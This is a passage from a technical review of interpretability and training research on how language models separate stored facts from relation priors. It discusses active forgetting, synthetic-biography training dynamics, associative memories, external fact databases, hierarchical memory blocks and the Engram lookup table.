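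The map suggests one way to separate recall from a prior. The vector $b$ is the same for every subject, as a relation prior would be, while $\beta Ws$ changes with the subject. The split isn't exact, because the average of $\beta Ws$ over subjects also belongs with the prior. A good map also doesn't show that its output is a fact. Strong co-occurrence between a subject and an object could produce a good map too, and the researchers counted every joint appearance of the two, whatever relation the text stated.

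The quality of a map contains information about frequency that the model's confidence does not. A regression using map scores from OLMo estimated how often objects appeared in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% using log probabilities and accuracy. But its estimates for the same object could vary widely. It predicted 5,826 occurrences of "Princess Diana" when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, while the actual count was 27,094.

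### Removing a co-occurrence to make room for the fact

Curvature and linear maps both fail to separate fact from co-occurrence. Zhang, Li and Wu tried to separate them in experiments with invented capitals, and concluded that training on plain statements mainly teaches a model which names go together.

They had traced this co-occurrence to the middle layers, and the knowledge the model could reason with to the lowest third. They turned this into a training method, which they call active forgetting:

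1. Train the model on the plain statements until its loss stops falling.
2. Return the upper two-thirds of the layers to their original weights.
3. Train the whole model again on the same text.

Once a model can predict every sentence from co-occurrence, the loss can't fall any further and training stops changing the weights. The reset makes the model's predictions worse again, so training can change the lowest third further. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B, and its last column uses real facts that had recently been added to Wikipedia.

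| Training on plain statements | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two invented facts combined | Real facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% | 61.3% |
| Lowest third of the layers only | 100% | 51.2% | 40.5% | 59.6% |
| With active forgetting | 100% | 71.3% | 51.2% | 66.2% |

The gains also appeared in the 70-billion-parameter model, where accuracy on two invented facts rose from 35.0% to 46.2%. The multiple-choice results are less reliable than the others because the researchers chose the learning rate and amount of training based on performance on that task.

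Active forgetting makes up only part of the shortfall from training on plain statements. Training on text that implied the facts gave 92.5% on the combined invented facts, so the reset closed less than a quarter of the gap. On the real facts, where such text gave 74.6%, the reset closed a little over a third. Part of the improvement could also come from restarting a stalled training run, regardless of what the upper layers contained. Resetting a different two-thirds of the layers would test this.

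The middle row of the table is the strongest evidence against assigning co-occurrence to particular layers. Training only the lowest third of the layers barely changed accuracy on combined facts, though it should have improved if those layers could learn only facts. Zhang, Li and Wu infer that co-occurrence moves into the lower layers when only those layers are trained. The middle layers can also relearn the same co-occurrence in the final step of active forgetting, so the finished model may use the facts better without storing them any more separately from co-occurrence.

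## Does training separate facts from priors, and can it be made to?

Zhang, Li and Wu taught invented facts to Llama 3, which had already learned its priors from ordinary text. To see the order in which a model learns priors and facts, researchers have to train one from scratch on text they control. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues did this with biographies of invented people.

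Each person had a unique name and six attributes: a date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. The researchers paired names and attributes at random, so a name gave no clue to the answers. They built the biographies from sentence templates that always put the name and the kind of attribute before the answer. For each person, they trained on 20 of the 25 templates per attribute and tested on the other five, so a model couldn't do well just by reciting sentences.

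Researchers can only estimate the relation prior for real facts, but here they can calculate it. A model that has learned the 800 possible birthplaces but nothing about individuals does best by giving each city a probability of 1/800, which results in an average loss of $\log 800$, or about 6.7. Zucchet and colleagues average the corresponding losses for all six attributes and call the result the no-knowledge baseline. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

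### The prior comes first

Their main model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters, and its training text covered 64,000 people. The loss fell to the baseline very early, which means the model had learned the relation prior. It stayed there for some time before the model began to learn individual facts, and the length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. The same phases appeared in larger models and in a recurrent network, which has no attention. On ordinary text, Pythia likewise learned to predict "the" before it learned to predict names.

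To find out what was changing during the plateau, the researchers saved copies of a model at several points in its training. They trained a new model from the same starting weights but forced it to use a saved copy's attention patterns. The new model had no plateau when those patterns came from after the original plateau. The delay therefore seems to come from learning where to attend. Until the position before the answer attends to the person's name, a wrong answer produces little useful correction to the weights that process the name.

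Attention patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the model attended mostly to the words that state the attribute, which is all the relation prior requires, so learning the prior made the facts harder to learn for a while. The model learned the prior before the facts, but the measurements average over attention heads, so they don't show whether the same heads were used first for the prior and then for the facts.

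### Famous people and strangers

Real text mentions some people far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the $i$-th person's probability of appearing proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so that everyone is equally common when $\alpha$ is 0 and a few people dominate when it is 1. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, however many people there were. The most common people appear often enough for the model to learn that the answer depends on the name, and the attention patterns it develops then work for everyone else. But the rarest people appear less often than they would if everyone were equally common, so the model learns their facts more slowly.

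Training on a subset of people first and then on everyone avoids much of this trade-off. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way got 94.9% of attributes right. That score also helps rule out co-occurrence as an explanation. Birthplaces and current cities come from the same list, and every biography mentions both, so a model that had learned only which words go with a name would mix up the two cities half the time. Even with perfect scores on the other four attributes, it couldn't get above 83%.

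The researchers also tested a model on 16,000 people who weren't in its training text. During the plateau, the model answered with the relation prior, which is the best answer about a person it hasn't seen. As soon as it began to learn facts about the people in its training text, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline. It now gave confident wrong answers about them, although it was less confident than about the people it had trained on.

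An experiment that removes recall to see what remains might find a different confident answer instead of the prior, because the model didn't keep an intact prior to use when it lacked a fact. Larger models may preserve the prior better. When Llama 3 8B lacked the name of someone's father or spouse, it usually spread its probability over many names. Ordinary text contains many names that appear only once, so training on it rewards keeping the prior available, whereas everyone in the synthetic biographies appeared repeatedly.

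Further training on new people damaged the old facts within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. The model's attention patterns hardly changed. A small MLP with no attention showed the same damage when trained on random associations and then on new ones. Stored facts can therefore degrade while the circuit that retrieves them stays in place.

### Heads that change roles

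In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed individual heads and MLP layers through the training of OLMo-7B, using about 40 checkpoints and 160 real facts. For each predicted token, they worked backward through the network and kept the components whose contributions exceeded a threshold. They then classified the components by where each one contributed. General components contribute throughout the sentence, relation-answer components contribute to the answers for a relation, and fact-answer components contribute only to the answers for particular facts. A small fourth group contributes mainly to subjects and answers.

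| Role of attention head | Number at first checkpoint | Number late in training | Chance of same role at next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Inactive | 911 | 601 | 96% |

General heads appeared before specialised ones, which resembles the order in the synthetic biographies. But fewer than half of the fact-answer heads kept that role from one checkpoint to the next, whereas heads dedicated to facts should keep it once the model has learned the facts.

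Part of this turnover comes from the definition of a fact-answer head. Each relation has only 12 to 20 facts, so a head can qualify by passing the threshold for just one of them, and a small fluctuation can change its label. Hakimi and colleagues also report an overlap of only 0.2 (where 1 means identical) between the fact-answer heads at the last intermediate checkpoint and those in the final model, which was trained on almost 1.9 trillion more tokens.

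The MLP layers looked steadier. Most contributed to everything throughout training, and the few that specialised usually became general again. The researchers caution that this could be an artefact of treating a whole layer, with its thousands of neurons, as one component and of using a higher threshold for MLP layers.

Relations such as a landmark's city reached 80% accuracy after 104 billion tokens, while relations whose answer is a person's name took 293 billion. Hakimi and colleagues attribute the delay to the larger number of prominent people in the training text. But a guess is also more likely to be right when there are fewer plausible answers, so the relation prior could explain some of the difference.

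### Storing many facts in one matrix

A weight matrix can act as an associative memory, which returns a stored answer when given the matching question. Let $e_x$ be the vector for a question, such as France's capital, and $u_{f(x)}$ the vector for its answer. The simplest memory adds up one term per fact:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

Multiplying $W$ by $e_x$ returns the right answer plus some of every other answer. The other answers contribute little if the question vectors are random and have many dimensions, because such vectors are nearly at right angles to each other.

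Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that the number of facts an associative memory can hold is roughly proportional to its number of weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. A matrix with 768 rows and columns could hold only 768 facts if the vectors had to be exactly perpendicular, but if they can be nearly perpendicular, the limit grows with the number of weights, which is about 590,000.

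Nichani and colleagues prove a similar result for MLP layers. A transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer can answer every question in their synthetic task if either layer is large enough to hold the facts. These results therefore give no reason to expect all facts to be in one kind of component. They also prove that, in a simplified model, training goes through a stage in which the output depends only on the relation, as it did in the synthetic biographies.

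The same formula suggests why facts and priors are hard to pull apart. Suppose that the vector for each question is the sum of a subject vector $e_s$ and a relation vector $e_r$, all perpendicular and of length 1. Then

$$W(e_s + e_r) = 2\,u_{\text{right}} + \sum_{\text{other facts about } s} u \;+ \sum_{\text{other facts with } r} u$$

The right answer gets 2 points, and every other stored fact that shares the question's subject or relation adds 1 point to its own answer. This is close to the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. If the memory holds 50 countries whose official language is English, then English gets 50 points and Japanese gets 2 when the question is about Japan. English's 50 points are a relation prior, made up entirely of facts about other countries. Deleting the part of $W$ that acts on $e_r$ would remove the prior, but Japanese would then score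 no higher than anything else stored about Japan.

Nichani and colleagues avoid this problem in their single-matrix result by assuming that no two questions share an answer. An MLP layer can handle shared answers because its neurons can respond disproportionately when both the subject and the relation match.

Storing a fact is also different from learning to use it. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built an MLP layer that already held a set of facts and trained only part of the attention. The task was to infer a relation from examples and apply it to a new subject, as in "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy, and the number needed grows far more slowly than the number of stored facts. The training required the model to name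 the relation before answering. A model that has stored many facts may need very little training to retrieve them in a new way.

### Moving facts into a database

Ordinary training mixes facts with priors, so some researchers have changed the architecture to store facts separately. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) do this most literally in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They used other language models to extract 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia and stored them in a database as subject, relation and object. Before stating a fact, their model writes a query with the subject and relation, and the database inserts the object into the text. The training loss excludes the inserted objects, so training does little to make the model memorise them.

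In their Napoleon example, the common knowledge that he had a mother and a birthplace stays in the weights, while the names Letizia Bonaparte and Ajaccio go into the database. The database includes famous subjects as well as obscure ones, so this division isn't mainly about frequency. Of all the designs, this one comes closest to separating the form of a relation from specific facts.

The table shows results for a model with 382 million parameters. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. T-REx, a part of LAMA, tests whether the missing word in a factual statement is among the first five words the model gives.

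| Model | FactScore | T-REx | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% | 37.7% |
| With the database | 31.9% | 58.1% | 37.8% |
| Same model, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% | – |

The language tests are a weak check, because random answers would score 30.7%. On T-REx, the model without its database still scored about three-quarters as high as the ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights, but priors could also account for much of that score, since always guessing a relation's most common answer gets some of LAMA right even with one attempt instead of five.

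Turning off the database may also remove some of the prior. During training, whenever the model looked up an object, it could copy the object from the text. It was therefore trained less to predict objects from either the subject or the relation. The fall from 52.0% to 38.5% could include the loss of both facts and some of the prior.

### A memory for rare topics

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple kept the facts in neural weights but activated only some of those weights for each text. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into topics and subtopics and gave each topic a block of extra MLP neurons. The model adds the blocks that match the text to a main network that is always in use. Training updates the main network on every document but each block only on related ones, so later documents on other subjects are less likely to overwrite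 a rare fact.

To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more neurons, they also trained a generic block of the same size for use with any text.

| Main network | "Common knowledge" tasks: generic → fetched | "Specific knowledge" tasks: generic → fetched |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 47.9% → 48.7% | 35.7% → 40.3% |
| 410 million | 55.5% → 56.1% | 41.8% → 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 64.4% → 64.5% | 51.3% → 54.9% |

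The "common knowledge" tasks mostly test understanding of a passage or sentence, so they don't show whether famous facts stay in the main network. A test on the atomic numbers of chemical elements is more informative. On the fifth of elements that appear least often in the training text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 17% without memory blocks and 83% with them. The blocks helped most with rare facts, while the main network could already recall many of the common ones.

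When the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. That is still far above chance with more than 100 possible numbers, so the main network or the remaining blocks must hold some of these facts.

Like the curvature edits, this design separates rare patterns from common ones, whether or not the patterns are facts. A block that the model uses only for chemistry can learn which words are common in chemistry as well as the atomic number of an element. Pouransari and colleagues found that fetched blocks also lowered the smallest model's perplexity on Wikipedia text as a whole, from 16.7 to 14.2, though better recall of facts would contribute to that drop.

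### Engram, a table of short phrases

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe a more radical store called Engram, which they developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position, the model takes the last two and the last three tokens and looks up a learned vector for each sequence in a very large table. The lookup ignores everything earlier in the text. A gate then decides how much of the result to add to the residual stream:

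$$\text{output} = \alpha v, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the normalised vector in the residual stream, and the model calculates $k$ and $v$ from what it looked up. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ is close to zero. By October 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used this design, with Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026).

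When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a 27-billion-parameter model, the model kept 29–44% of its scores on factual benchmarks but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts. They caution that some of the drop may have occurred because the model had never run without the table in training.

The table may also store the identities of subjects more than the facts about them. An ordinary model needs several layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person. If the table does this instead, switching it off could leave the rest of the network unable to identify her, even if the facts about her are stored in those remaining layers. Reading comprehension would suffer less, since a model can copy a name from a passage without identifying the person.

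Training with a table seems to have moved knowledge into the table more than it added knowledge. A model of the same size without a table scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 50.7% for the model with one, but switching off the table would lower the second score to about 15%. The table helped more on a set of reasoning tasks, raising the score from 50.9% to 55.9%, perhaps because the early layers no longer had to assemble names. Common facts don't stay in the main network in this design, because frequent phrases use the table most.

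Engram therefore supports separating information learned in training from information in the prompt, but it is evidence against a clean split between facts and priors. Cheng and colleagues call the retrieved vectors "context-independent priors", yet removing them destroys most factual recall. The gate opens for "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way" but also for "By the way". Some entries could even hold a complete fact. In "The capital of France is", the three tokens ending at "France" are "capital of France", which contain both the subject and the relation. If the vector for that phrase makes "Paris" more likely, it stores a fact that is also a statistic about which word tends to follow those three.
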